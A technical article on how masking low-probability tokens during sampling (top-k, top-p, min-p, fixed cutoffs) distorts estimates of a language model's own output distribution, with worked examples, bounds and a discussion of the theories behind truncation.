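# Masking low-probability tokens when sampling from a language model, and what it does to estimates of the model's distribution

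## What a probability cutoff does at each step of sampling

A language model takes a piece of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Researchers use these probabilities to find out, for example, how often a model refuses a request, which of several answers it favours, and whether it can produce a dangerous reply at all. There are far too many possible outputs to list, so researchers usually sample hundreds or thousands at random and count the results. Common sampling software can also discard unlikely words before choosing each word. This cutoff changes the probabilities of individual words, so the counts describe a different distribution from the model's own.

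### From logits to whole outputs

A model reads and writes text as tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes one real number zᵢ, called a logit, for each token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one. The result is the next-token distribution, the conditional distribution of the next token given everything before it.

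The probability of a whole output follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and an output of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

where the last token is a special one that marks the end of the text. Three tokens with conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make an output with probability 0.09. To sample, the software draws one token in proportion to its probability, appends it to the text, runs the network again, and repeats until it draws the end token or reaches a length limit. Each output then turns up with the probability that the chain rule gives it, so the share of samples with some property is an unbiased estimate of the model's probability of that property.

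This holds at temperature one. The software divides all logits by the temperature T before the softmax. Values below one sharpen the distribution, values above one flatten it, and T = 1 leaves it unchanged. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of", where the token "light" has a probability of 98.3% at temperature one and 34.4% at temperature three. Changing the temperature shifts probability between tokens but never reduces any token's probability to zero.

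### What it means for an output to be possible

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. For a softmax with finite logits the support is not very informative. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has some probability at every step, and a product of positive numbers is positive. It follows, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*, that every finite completion the generation rules permit has a positive probability. That covers a correct proof and a page of random characters alike. It even covers eccentric spellings of ordinary text, such as a common word built letter by letter from single-character tokens; *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) treats the probability that leaks to such strings as a problem in its own right. (On a real machine the very smallest probabilities round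 to zero, which makes no difference here.)

So the question of whether a model *can* produce a given output has a trivial answer, and a useful definition of what is possible for a model needs a probability level or a sampling budget. Practical support is the set of outputs or successes whose probability exceeds a stated positive level, or that appear in a stated number of samples. Wu and colleagues use both versions for test questions with checkable answers. The two are linked because an outcome with probability s appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 0.001, that is about 10% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. The same formula gives an upper bound on the success probability when every sample fails. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, this bound is about 0.00037 with 95% confidence.

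A level of this kind applies to a whole outcome, but a sampling cutoff applies to single tokens, so an outcome can easily pass one and fail the other. A fluent answer of 300 tokens has a tiny probability as a whole even if each token in it is likely, while an outcome with a large total probability can consist entirely of unlikely tokens. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) uses a token-level cutoff to define the "ε-truncated support" of a network, which is the set of strings in which every token has a conditional probability above ε. A sampler with a fixed cutoff can produce these strings and, apart from one special case described below, no others.

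### The fixed cutoff

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, introduced this sampler under the name ε-sampling. At each step it computes the next-token distribution p as usual and then compares every token with a fixed number ε. The tokens with p(v) > ε form the kept set A, and the software masks the rest. The kept mass Z is the sum of p(v) over the kept set. The sampler draws the next token from

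q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in A, and q(v) = 0 otherwise.

One small difference between implementations is whether they keep a token whose probability is exactly ε. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation of a widely used software library, and *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023), a study of machine translation, both describe rules that keep it.

Masking sets the probabilities of the masked tokens to zero and multiplies those of the kept tokens by 1/Z. The ratios among the kept tokens don't change, so q is p conditional on the kept set. The total variation distance between p and q, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, is 1 − Z. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove a more general version for pairs of truncation rules in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*. The formula here is the case in which one of the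 two rules truncates nothing.

The error at a step therefore depends on Z, which ε constrains only weakly. Each masked token has probability at most ε, but this limits their total probability only to ε times the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For ε = 0.0009 and 50,000 tokens, that limit is 45, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

If no token passes the cutoff, most software keeps the single most likely one. Hugging Face does this by setting a minimum number of tokens to keep, which is one by default. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) includes the fallback in its formula. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the most likely token has a probability of at least 1/V, so the fallback can happen only if ε exceeds 1/V. (Under the strict rule, p > ε, a uniform distribution also triggers it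 at ε = 1/V exactly.) With 50,000 tokens, 1/V is 0.00002. The cutoffs in common use are larger than that, so the fallback is possible, but it needs a very flat distribution. At ε = 0.0009, more than 1,100 tokens must share the probability, and at ε = 0.02, a value that Freitag and colleagues chose for translation, more than fifty must. The fallback distorts the distribution severely. If 100 tokens have a probability of 0.01 each and ε is 0.02, the kept set is a single token with a kept mass of 0.01, and the sampler outputs that token with certainty.

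### Four rules on one distribution

Three other truncation rules are widely used. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. All three then rescale the remaining probabilities and draw a token, as ε-sampling does. As Khanbayov and Kurban observe, all four rules sort the vocabulary by probability and keep everything down to some point in the list, so at any one step they differ only in where that point falls.

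A hypothetical model has a vocabulary of eight tokens and is given the prompt "She keeps a pet". The table shows its next-token probabilities before and after applying each rule.

| Next token | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Min-p, 0.1 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.500 | 0.610 | 0.562 | 0.538 | 0.508 |
| cat | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| rabbit | 0.120 | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
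| snake | 0.070 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| parrot | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| goat | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| lizard | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| tarantula | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Kept mass Z** | **1** | **0.82** | **0.89** | **0.93** | **0.985** |

Min-p's threshold is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Top-p keeps five tokens because the first four have a total probability of only 0.89. Suppose we want to estimate how often this model names a reptile. The true figure is 0.095, for snake and lizard together. Top-k gives zero, no matter how many samples we draw. Min-p gives 0.079 and top-p gives 0.075, because both remove lizard and increase the probability of snake. The fixed cutoff keeps both reptiles and gives 0.096, which is slightly too high. An estimate can therefore be too low or too high, depending on which of the relevant tokens are kept. The ranking of the rules in this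 table depends on their settings (top-k with k = 7 would reproduce the last column).

At temperatures other than one, it also matters whether the sampler applies the temperature before or after the cutoff. The min-p software applies the temperature first, whereas the formula in Freitag and colleagues compares the unscaled probabilities with ε.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written passages. On average, a cutoff of 0.0009 kept 44 tokens and 94% of the probability, and a cutoff of 0.0003 kept 91 tokens and 96%. Top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50 each kept 92%. These averages don't show where each rule cuts most. Hewitt and colleagues found that top-p truncates hardest where the model is nearly certain. When a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at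 0.95 permits no other continuation. A fixed cutoff truncates hardest where many tokens share the probability. After the opening word "The", top-p leaves more than ten thousand possible words, and a fixed cutoff would have to be impractically small to leave as many. Hewitt and colleagues call this behaviour "a clear failure" of ε-sampling, their own fixed-cutoff method, and propose a variant whose cutoff falls as the distribution gets flatter.

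### Five hundred names

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The new teacher's name was". Thirty common names have a probability of 0.02 each, for a total of 0.60, and 500 less common names have a probability of 0.0008 each, for a total of 0.40. The model therefore produces one of the less common names 40% of the time, and none of them would seem strange to a reader.

A cutoff of ε = 0.001 masks all 500 of the less common names. The kept mass is 0.60, so each common name rises from 0.02 to 0.033. Each masked token had a probability below 0.001, and someone who looked at them one at a time might well conclude that little was missing. Drawing more samples would not reveal the loss. None of the 500 names would appear in 8,192 draws, and the upper bound from Wu and colleagues on the chance of getting any of them would be below 0.00037. That bound is correct for the sampler, but the model's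 own probability of producing one of these names is 0.40.

Hugging Face's documentation cites a recommended range for ε of 0.0003 to 0.0009. The lower end leaves this distribution unchanged, while the upper end removes 40% of its probability. The other three rules also mask many of the 500 names. Min-p masks all of them at any setting in the range of 0.05 to 0.1 that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Top-k with k = 50 keeps 20, and because the 500 names tie, the software's tie-breaking rule determines which 20. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the most of the three, 375.

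The numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. Freitag and colleagues show one step of an English-to-German translation at which only five of 32,000 tokens have a probability of at least 0.02. The rest together hold 21.4% of the mass. A cutoff of 0.02 would leave a kept mass of 0.786 at that step and raise the correct token's probability from 19.3% to 24.6%.

### Good text and accurate measurement

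People truncate because long samples from the full distribution can become incoherent. When Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, plain sampling soon produced talking cattle and a quotation that reads "Lunch, marge." They explain this by arguing that tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together create a substantial chance of a bad draw, and that the model then has to continue from text that includes it. Even a small share of probability masked at each step adds up over a long output, but whether the masked tokens are mistakes is a separate question.

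The effect also appears outside stories and in models other than GPT-2. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Sampling at temperature one without truncation gave 17.5% accuracy. Top-p at 0.9 raised this to 27.7%, and min-p raised it to 30.9%. Stronger models probably need less of this help. Hewitt writes in *Generation Algorithms*, a set of lecture notes, that plain sampling keeps getting better as models and their training data improve.

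Truncation can therefore help anyone who wants correct answers or readable prose, but it distorts estimates of the model's own distribution. Mistral 7B solves an estimated 17.5% of these problems when its own probabilities decide every token, and 27.7% with a top-p filter. The second figure is the better guide to a product that ships with the filter, but it is ten points too high as an estimate for the model alone. Garcés Arias and colleagues make this distinction in their notation by defining a text generator as a model together with a truncation rule. Hewitt and colleagues also separate generating text from scoring it. A scorer should give poor text a low but nonzero probability so that it can still rank one poor text above another, whereas a generator may do better never to produce poor text. Someone who samples to learn the model's probabilities needs what a scorer provides, so the improbable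 tokens have to stay in.

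## How small cuts add up over a whole output

At each step, a cutoff moves a probability of 1 − Z from the masked tokens to the kept ones. A long answer takes hundreds of steps. The chain rule gives their exact combined effect, which can be large even if every cut is tiny.

### From one step to a whole output

Take a fixed prompt, and let p(y) be the model's probability of an output y and q(y) the truncated sampler's. An output is reachable if every one of its tokens, including the end token, belongs to the kept set at its own step. The truncated sampler draws each of these tokens with probability p/Z instead of p. Multiplying along the output gives

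q(y) = p(y) / W(y), with W(y) = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ

for a reachable output, and q(y) = 0 for any other. Each Zₜ is the kept mass after the particular tokens that come before step t in y, so W differs from output to output. The product W(y) is the importance weight of y. It is at most 1, and multiplying q(y) by it gives back p(y).

The formula holds however the software picks the kept set. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* for constrained decoding, in which software masks every token that would break a required format such as JSON. The formula also covers the fallback to the single most likely token, with Z equal to that token's probability.

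*Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) gives a small example. A model continues "The cat sat on" by two words, and the sampler keeps the two most likely words at each step. For the first word, it keeps "a", with probability 0.1, and "the", with probability 0.3, so the kept mass is 0.4. After "a", the two kept words have probabilities of 0.1 each, for a kept mass of 0.2. After "the", they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for a kept mass of 0.8.

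| Continuation | Model, p | Weight, W | Truncated sampler, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a fence" | 0.01 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.125 |
| "a" and the other kept word | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| "the" and its likelier kept word | 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.5625 |
| "the" and its less likely kept word | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.1875 |
| All other continuations | 0.74 | none | 0 |

The model writes "a fence" once in a hundred tries, and the truncated sampler writes it once in eight.

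### The lost mass

Adding up p(y) over all reachable outputs gives the probability that an untruncated output contains no token the cutoff would have masked. Because p(y) = q(y) · W(y), the same sum is the average weight of the truncated sampler's outputs, written E_q[W]. The lost mass is the remainder:

L = 1 − E_q[W]

In the example, a quarter of the truncated outputs have a weight of 0.08 and three quarters have a weight of 0.32. The average, E_q[W], is 0.26, so L is 0.74, which agrees with the last row of the table. The formula is useful because it gives L, which concerns outputs the truncated sampler can never produce, using only the outputs the sampler does produce and the kept masses along them.

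L is also the probability that the truncated and untruncated samplers produce different texts when they share random draws, a construction that Khanbayov and Kurban use. At each step, we draw a token from the model's full distribution. If the token is in the kept set, both samplers use it. If the cutoff masks it, the untruncated sampler still uses it, the truncated sampler draws again from the kept set, and the two continue independently from then on. Each text, taken alone, still follows its own sampler's distribution. A behaviour can appear in one text and not the other only if the texts differ, so the truncated sampler's frequency for any behaviour is within L of the untruncated sampler's, apart from sampling noise.

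No number smaller than L would work for every behaviour, because the event "the output contains at least one masked token" has probability L under the model and zero under the truncated sampler. L is therefore the total variation distance between p and q. This is a special case of a theorem by Khanbayov and Kurban about pairs of truncation rules. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) covers this distance for two arbitrary language models, where it is generally hard to estimate. With truncation it is easy to estimate, because the ratio between p and q is a product of numbers the sampler already computes.

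But few researchers want to measure how often an output contains a masked token. For the behaviours they study, the error can be much smaller than L, or zero.

### Bounds for a particular behaviour

A behaviour B is any property that an output either has or lacks, such as containing a refusal. The model's probability of B has one part from reachable outputs and another from unreachable ones. The reachable part is E_q[1_B · W], the average over truncated samples of a number that equals W when the sample shows B and zero when it does not. The unreachable part lies somewhere between zero and L. Therefore

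E_q[1_B · W] ≤ P_p(B) ≤ E_q[1_B · W] + L

The two bounds are always L apart. Taking more truncated samples improves the estimates of the bounds but doesn't narrow the gap, because the samples contain no information about which unreachable outputs show B.

Importance weighting can correct for outcomes that are sampled too often or too rarely, but not for outcomes that are never sampled. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes the same problem in training, where a model learns from samples generated by an earlier version of itself. If the sampling step uses top-p and the training step does not, the model being trained gives probability to tokens that the sampler could never draw. One remedy is to apply the sampler's mask during training as well, which changes the target to fit the samples. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* use the simpler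 remedy of sampling without truncation.

The error in the raw frequency also splits into two parts:

q(B) − P_p(B) = E_q[1_B · (1 − W)] − P_p(B and unreachable)

The first part is the probability that rescaling adds to reachable outputs with behaviour B. The second is the model's probability of unreachable outputs with B, which the sampler never produces. If B always requires a masked token, the truncated frequency is zero however common B is. If every output with B is reachable, the truncated frequency is too high, unless the cutoff masks nothing along those outputs. Most behaviours occur in both reachable and unreachable outputs. In the cat example, the model starts with "a" 10% of the time. Truncation adds 23 percentage points to the reachable continuations and removes 8 points of unreachable ones, so the truncated frequency is 25%.

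The inflation can be large for a single long output, even when the cut at each step is small. Suppose a model reproduces a particular 200-token passage word for word with probability 0.1%, and the kept mass is 0.99 at every step. The weight is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134, so truncation multiplies the passage's probability by about 7.5. Someone using truncated samples to measure how often the model recites this passage from its training data would report about 0.75%.

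Accumulated cuts matter much less for behaviours that the model settles early. The derivation also applies to just the first n tokens of an output, so the bounds for a behaviour that depends only on the first ten tokens need only the weights and lost mass of those ten. For "starts with 'a'", the two-word bounds are 0.02 and 0.76. The first word alone gives a lower bound of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, which equals the true probability, and an upper bound of 0.70. If the model answers a yes-or-no question in its first token, the truncated frequency of that answer can therefore be accurate even if a thousand-token explanation follows and almost always contains a token the cutoff would mask.

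### The arithmetic of length

If the cutoff kept the same mass Z at every step, an output of n tokens would survive it with probability Zⁿ. The table gives the lost mass, 1 − Zⁿ.

| Kept mass per step | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
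| 0.96 | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If masking keeps a mass of 0.999 at each token, it removes 63% of the 1,000-token outputs the model would have written. It removes half of the outputs once they reach about 690 tokens. With a kept mass of 0.99, that takes 69 tokens, and with 0.96 it takes 17.

The last row uses the average kept mass that Garcés Arias and colleagues measured for a cutoff of 0.0003. If every step had that kept mass, 98% of 100-token outputs sampled without the mask would contain at least one token that the cutoff masks. The actual percentage could be higher or lower, because kept mass can vary from step to step and the average doesn't show how it varies.

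For the same average kept mass, uneven cuts within one output reduce its weight more than even cuts do. If 90 steps have a kept mass of 1 and ten have 0.6, the average is 0.96, but the output's weight is 0.6%, compared with 1.7% if every step had 0.96. Differences between outputs have the opposite effect and reduce the total loss. If half of a model's outputs are routine text that the cutoff never touches, and the other half have a kept mass of 0.92 at every step, the average is again 0.96, but the lost mass is about 50% because the routine half loses nothing. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that, for human-written text, the rate at which truncation excludes single tokens does not determine how many passages it makes unreachable, because exclusions can depend on one another. Their 96% also comes from contexts that people wrote, and the kept mass along a model's own outputs may differ.

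The number of uncertain steps therefore matters more than the number of tokens. When a model is nearly sure of the next token, the kept mass is 1 or very close to it. If a 1,000-token answer has 950 such steps and 50 with a kept mass of 0.98, the lost mass is 64%, about the same as if every step had a kept mass of 0.999. Kempton and Burrell expect rescaling to have smaller effects in models with more certain predictions. One very uncertain step can also outweigh many small cuts. In the earlier example, the step that chooses the teacher's name has a kept mass of 0.60, so it loses as much mass as 510 steps at 0.999.

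Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle for long outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D from p to q is the average, over truncated outputs, of the logarithm of q(y)/p(y). Each step contributes −log Z, so D is the average of −log W. Reddy and colleagues call this sum a "projection tax". The lost mass L is at most 1 − exp(−D). Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that, for this bound to guarantee L below 10%, the average of −log Z per token must be no more than about 0.0001 over 1,024 tokens, and about 0.000003 over 32,768 tokens. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a few outputs with extremely small weights can make the divergence large while the lost mass stays small.

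### Zero hits in ten thousand samples

The most serious errors concern rare behaviours, because researchers often sample a model many times precisely to show that something almost never happens.

Suppose a model nearly always refuses a dangerous request. Its reply begins with a particular token with probability 0.004, and half of the replies that begin this way comply. The model never complies otherwise, so its true compliance rate is 0.002. If a researcher draws 10,000 samples with a cutoff of 0.005, the cutoff masks that first token and none of the samples comply.

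After n failures in a row, the upper limit at confidence 1 − α is 1 − α^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies this formula to adverse events in small medical trials. For 95% confidence and 10,000 samples, the limit is 0.0003, the same as the shortcut 3/n (the rule of three) gives. The model's true rate is almost seven times as high. Over a million such requests, the researcher would expect at most 300 compliant replies, but the model would give about 2,000.

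Without the cutoff, the researcher would expect 20 compliant replies, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in a billion, but the cutoff makes zero the only possible result. As with the teachers' names, the bound applies to the truncated sampler, whose compliance rate q(B) is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against concluding from zero observed events that a drug has no such effect, and advises them to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. Sampling cannot detect a behaviour when the cutoff masks the only route to it, and a larger sample makes the false conclusion look stronger.

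Adding the lost mass, L, makes the bound valid. Since P_p(B) is at most q(B) + L, the corrected limit is 0.0003 + L. If the cutoff only ever removes the masked first token, L is 0.004 and the limit is 0.0043, about twice the true rate. A million samples would shrink the first term to 0.000003 but would not change L.

The repaired bound is only as informative as L is small. If the replies run to another 300 tokens with a kept mass of 0.999 at each step, L rises to about 0.26, and all the researcher can conclude is that the model complies at most 26% of the time. If the opening tokens already decide whether a reply complies, the researcher can use the lost mass of those tokens alone and return to a limit near 0.004. Otherwise the way to get a tight bound is to sample without the cutoff. (The calculation also takes L as known. An estimate of L brings its own uncertainty, which belongs in the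 bound too.)

### Redrawing a token or the whole output

It is tempting to think of truncated sampling as the model's distribution with the unreachable outputs taken out. That would be true if the sampler, on drawing a masked token, threw away the whole output and started again from the prompt. Kempton and Burrell describe exactly this procedure: sample from the full model, accept the output if every token is in its kept set, and otherwise repeat. The accepted outputs follow

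r(y) = p(y) / (1 − L)

for reachable y. All of them gain by the same factor, so an output that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. The procedure is slow, since with L at 0.98 it discards 49 of every 50 outputs.

Ordinary truncation redraws only the disallowed token and keeps the text before it. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, note that redrawing a token until it falls in the allowed set has the same result as masking and rescaling, and takes 1/Z draws on average. This takes much less computation than starting over, but it multiplies each output's probability by its own factor, 1/W(y). In the cat example, whole-output rescaling gives "a fence" a probability of 0.01/0.26, or 0.038, and step-by-step rescaling gives it 0.125.

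The difference arises because the step-by-step sampler picks each token without accounting for how much masking lies ahead. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates this with strings of three binary digits, where each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A constraint permits only strings with exactly one 1, which leaves 001, 010 and 100. All three are equally likely under the model, so whole-output rescaling gives each a probability of one third. The step-by-step sampler picks 1 as the first digit half the time, because both digits are still allowed at that point. The remaining digits must then be 0, so 100 gets a probability of one half, and 001 and 010 get a quarter each. A fixed cutoff has the same effect. The sampler enters a branch in proportion to the probability of its first token, and if most of the continuations are later masked,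 the few that remain share the whole branch's probability.

The two distributions can disagree about which outputs are likelier. Suppose one output has a probability of 0.02 and a weight of 0.4, and another has a probability of 0.01 and a weight of 0.1. Step-by-step sampling divides each probability by its weight, giving 0.05 and 0.10, so the second output becomes the likelier one. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) prove that for some models the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of rescaling grows in proportion to the maximum length. They also prove that it is at most T · log(1/m), where T is the maximum length and m is the smallest kept mass at any step. Top-p at 0.9 keeps m at 0.9 or above, but a fixed cutoff guarantees no comparable minimum.

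Gareev and colleagues point out that step-by-step rescaling favours longer outputs more than whole-output rescaling does, because each extra token brings another factor of 1/Z, where Z is the kept mass at that step. But whole-output rescaling can be worse for measuring a model. Suppose a model's first token determines whether the answer has ten further tokens or 500, with equal probability. Suppose also that the kept mass is 1 at the first step and 0.99 at each later step. Step-by-step rescaling gives short answers half the time, as the model does. Whole-output rescaling discards about 10% of the short answers and 99.3% of the long ones, so 99.3% of the remaining answers are short.

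Both distributions have a total variation distance of L from the model, because both assign zero probability to every unreachable output and neither lowers the probability of any reachable one. However, the error affects different behaviours in each. Whole-output rescaling preserves the ratios between the probabilities of complete reachable outputs, which matters when comparing two particular answers. Step-by-step rescaling gives better estimates for choices that the model makes early and then follows with a lot of text.

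The distinction affects how to use the importance weights. Lipkin and colleagues use the kept mass at each step to weight partial outputs in sequential Monte Carlo, a method that develops many texts in parallel, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. This moves the samples from the step-by-step distribution towards the whole-output one, which is the right target when the user wants the constraint, for example to get valid database queries. A researcher studying the model itself wants its distribution without the constraint. Dividing the weighted count of a behaviour by the sum of the weights estimates its frequency among reachable outputs, which in the example above is the misleading 99.3%. Dividing by the number of samples instead gives the lower bound on the model's own probability, and adding L gives the upper bound.

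### Entropy and the number of distinct outputs

Researchers also sample repeatedly to learn how varied a model's outputs are. They usually measure variety with entropy, the average of −log₂ of an outcome's probability, in bits. A uniform choice among 32 outcomes has an entropy of five bits.

At any single step, removing the least likely tokens and rescaling the rest lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. For the 530 teachers' names in the earlier example, entropy falls from 7.5 bits to 4.9, which is equivalent to going from about 181 equally likely names to 30.

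Kempton and Burrell state that top-k and top-p produce distributions with lower entropy than the model's, because they reduce the choice of tokens. This is usually true of whole outputs too, but there are exceptions. Suppose a model opens with one particular token half the time and then makes 20 choices between two equally likely words. The other half of the time, it opens with one of 1,000 rare tokens, each with a probability of 0.0005, and stops. The entropy of the whole output is about 16 bits. A cutoff of 0.001 masks all the rare openings, which removes 1,000 possible outputs. Every output now includes the 20 choices, so the entropy rises to 20 bits. The case is artificial, but it shows that a diversity score from truncated samples is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the model's diversity.

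The number of distinct outputs in a sample is easier to misread. In 100 draws from the full distribution of teachers' names, the expected number of different names is about 64, and in 1,000 draws it is about 305. With the cutoff at 0.001, the figures are 29 and 30. Someone who plots distinct names against sample size with this cutoff would see the curve flatten almost at once, and might reasonably conclude that the model can produce only about 30 names, when the limit actually comes from the sampler.

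The same problem affects measures of how much of a distribution a set of samples covers. Li and colleagues treat truncated generation as a tree with the masked branches cut off, and define coverage as the total truncated probability, Σ q(y), of the distinct outputs found so far. Ordinary sampling gains coverage more and more slowly because it keeps repeating outputs, so they explore the tree systematically instead. Measuring coverage with q is sensible for their purpose, which is to get better answers from a fixed amount of computation. But the same outputs cover Σ q(y) · W(y) of the model's own distribution, which can never exceed 1 − L. With a lost mass of 0.63, even a complete list of everything the truncated sampler can produce would cover only 37% of the model's distribution.

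## Whether the masked tokens are errors or real possibilities

So far, any departure from the model's own distribution has counted as error. The researchers who developed truncation usually use human text as the standard instead. Language models learn to imitate human text, but they do so imperfectly. If their mistakes are mainly among the improbable tokens, masking those tokens brings the distribution closer to human language, and the truncated samples are more accurate by that standard.

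### Smoothing and the case for a fixed cutoff

Training favors models that keep some probability on every token. The loss on each token of real text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so ruling out a token that then appears produces an extremely large loss. Developers also tend to use each batch of text only once, so each new batch may contain something unexpected. Hewitt and colleagues argue that, under these conditions, keeping a little probability on the whole vocabulary is the most efficient way to guard against very large losses.

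Hewitt and colleagues compare this to smoothing in n-gram models, an older kind of language model that counts which words followed each short phrase in its training text. A combination that never occurred has a count of zero, so engineers mix in a small uniform probability for every word. When Hewitt and colleagues sampled from a smoothed 5-gram model, the text was coherent from phrase to phrase until the sampler drew a word from the uniform part. The resulting phrase had never appeared in the training text, so the following words also came from the uniform part, and the text became gibberish.

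Their description of a neural model has the same form. For a given context,

p(v) = λ · p*(v) + (1 − λ) · u(v)

where p* is the true distribution of human text, u is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution, and λ is the share of the model's probability that comes from p*. With a vocabulary of V tokens, u(v) lies between (1 − c)/V and (1 + c)/V for some constant c, and λ never falls below a minimum λ₀. Hewitt and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of this minimum. If people would never write a certain token in this context, p*(v) is zero and all of the token's probability comes from smoothing. Therefore

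p(v) ≤ (1 − λ₀)(1 + c) / V

Any token with a probability above the bound must belong to the true support, the set of tokens with p*(v) above zero. ε-sampling is based on this reasoning. If ε is set at the bound, the sampler keeps only tokens that people might write.

With λ₀ = 0.8, a small c and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound is about 0.000004. The values of ε that worked best in the experiments were 75 to 225 times higher than this bound, ranging from 0.0003 to 0.0009 depending on the size of the GPT-2 model. These cutoffs mask a token with a probability of 0.0002, even though it is a real continuation under the theory's assumptions.

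Hewitt and colleagues could not calculate ε from the bound, because nobody knows λ₀ or c for a real model. They instead tried several values and kept those that scored highest on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. GPT-2 XL scored 0.941 with ε-sampling, compared with 0.882 for plain sampling in an earlier team's test. The higher score is a good reason to use a cutoff when generating text, but because MAUVE evaluates the collection as a whole, it doesn't show that each masked token was a mistake.

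### A cutoff that falls as the options multiply

Because a fixed ε fails after an opening such as "The", Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a token's probability should also be low relative to the rest of the distribution before a sampler masks it. The variant they propose, η-sampling, masks tokens at or below

η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−h))

where h is the entropy of the next-token distribution, here measured with natural logarithms. The term exp(−h) is the probability that each token would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. For ε = 0.0009, η equals ε until the distribution is as spread out as 33 equally likely tokens, and then it falls.

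In the earlier example, the distribution over teachers' names is as spread out as one over 181 equally likely names. With ε = 0.001, η is therefore about 0.0316/181, or 0.00017. The fixed cutoff removes the 500 less common names, which have a probability of 0.0008 each, but η-sampling keeps them all.

Lowering the threshold for flatter distributions relies on the assumption that a flat distribution usually reflects plentiful evidence. For example, a model has seen so many continuations of "The" that it needs less smoothing there. Hewitt and colleagues call this probably the most tenuous of their assumptions, since a model could also produce a flat distribution because it has little idea what comes next. In a blog post about the method, they advise against using ε-sampling, which has a fixed cutoff, in practice. They point out that high-entropy distributions often contain names, places and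 things, and that a fixed cutoff leaves only the most common of these.

### A guarantee that depends on the model's worst error

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a second argument for truncation, which does not assume uniform smoothing. It assumes a limit on the model's underestimates, so that in a given context log p(v) is never more than δ below log p*(v). Then p(v) is at least exp(−δ) · p*(v) for every token v.

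Probabilities add up to one, so if the model gives one token too much probability, it must give others too little. The shortfall on a token w is at most (1 − exp(−δ)) · p*(w), and the shortfalls on all other tokens add up to at most 1 − exp(−δ), so no token's probability can exceed its true value by more than that. A token outside the true support has true probability zero, so the model gives it at most 1 − exp(−δ), and any threshold at or above this level discards every such token.

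The expression 1 − exp(−δ) is simply the largest fraction by which the model underestimates any token's true probability. To justify a cutoff of 0.0009, the theorem needs a model that never underestimates a token by more than 0.09%. If the model gives one token half the probability it should have, the guarantee requires a threshold of 0.5, which would leave at most one token in the kept set. (A lower threshold might still discard every bad token, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.)

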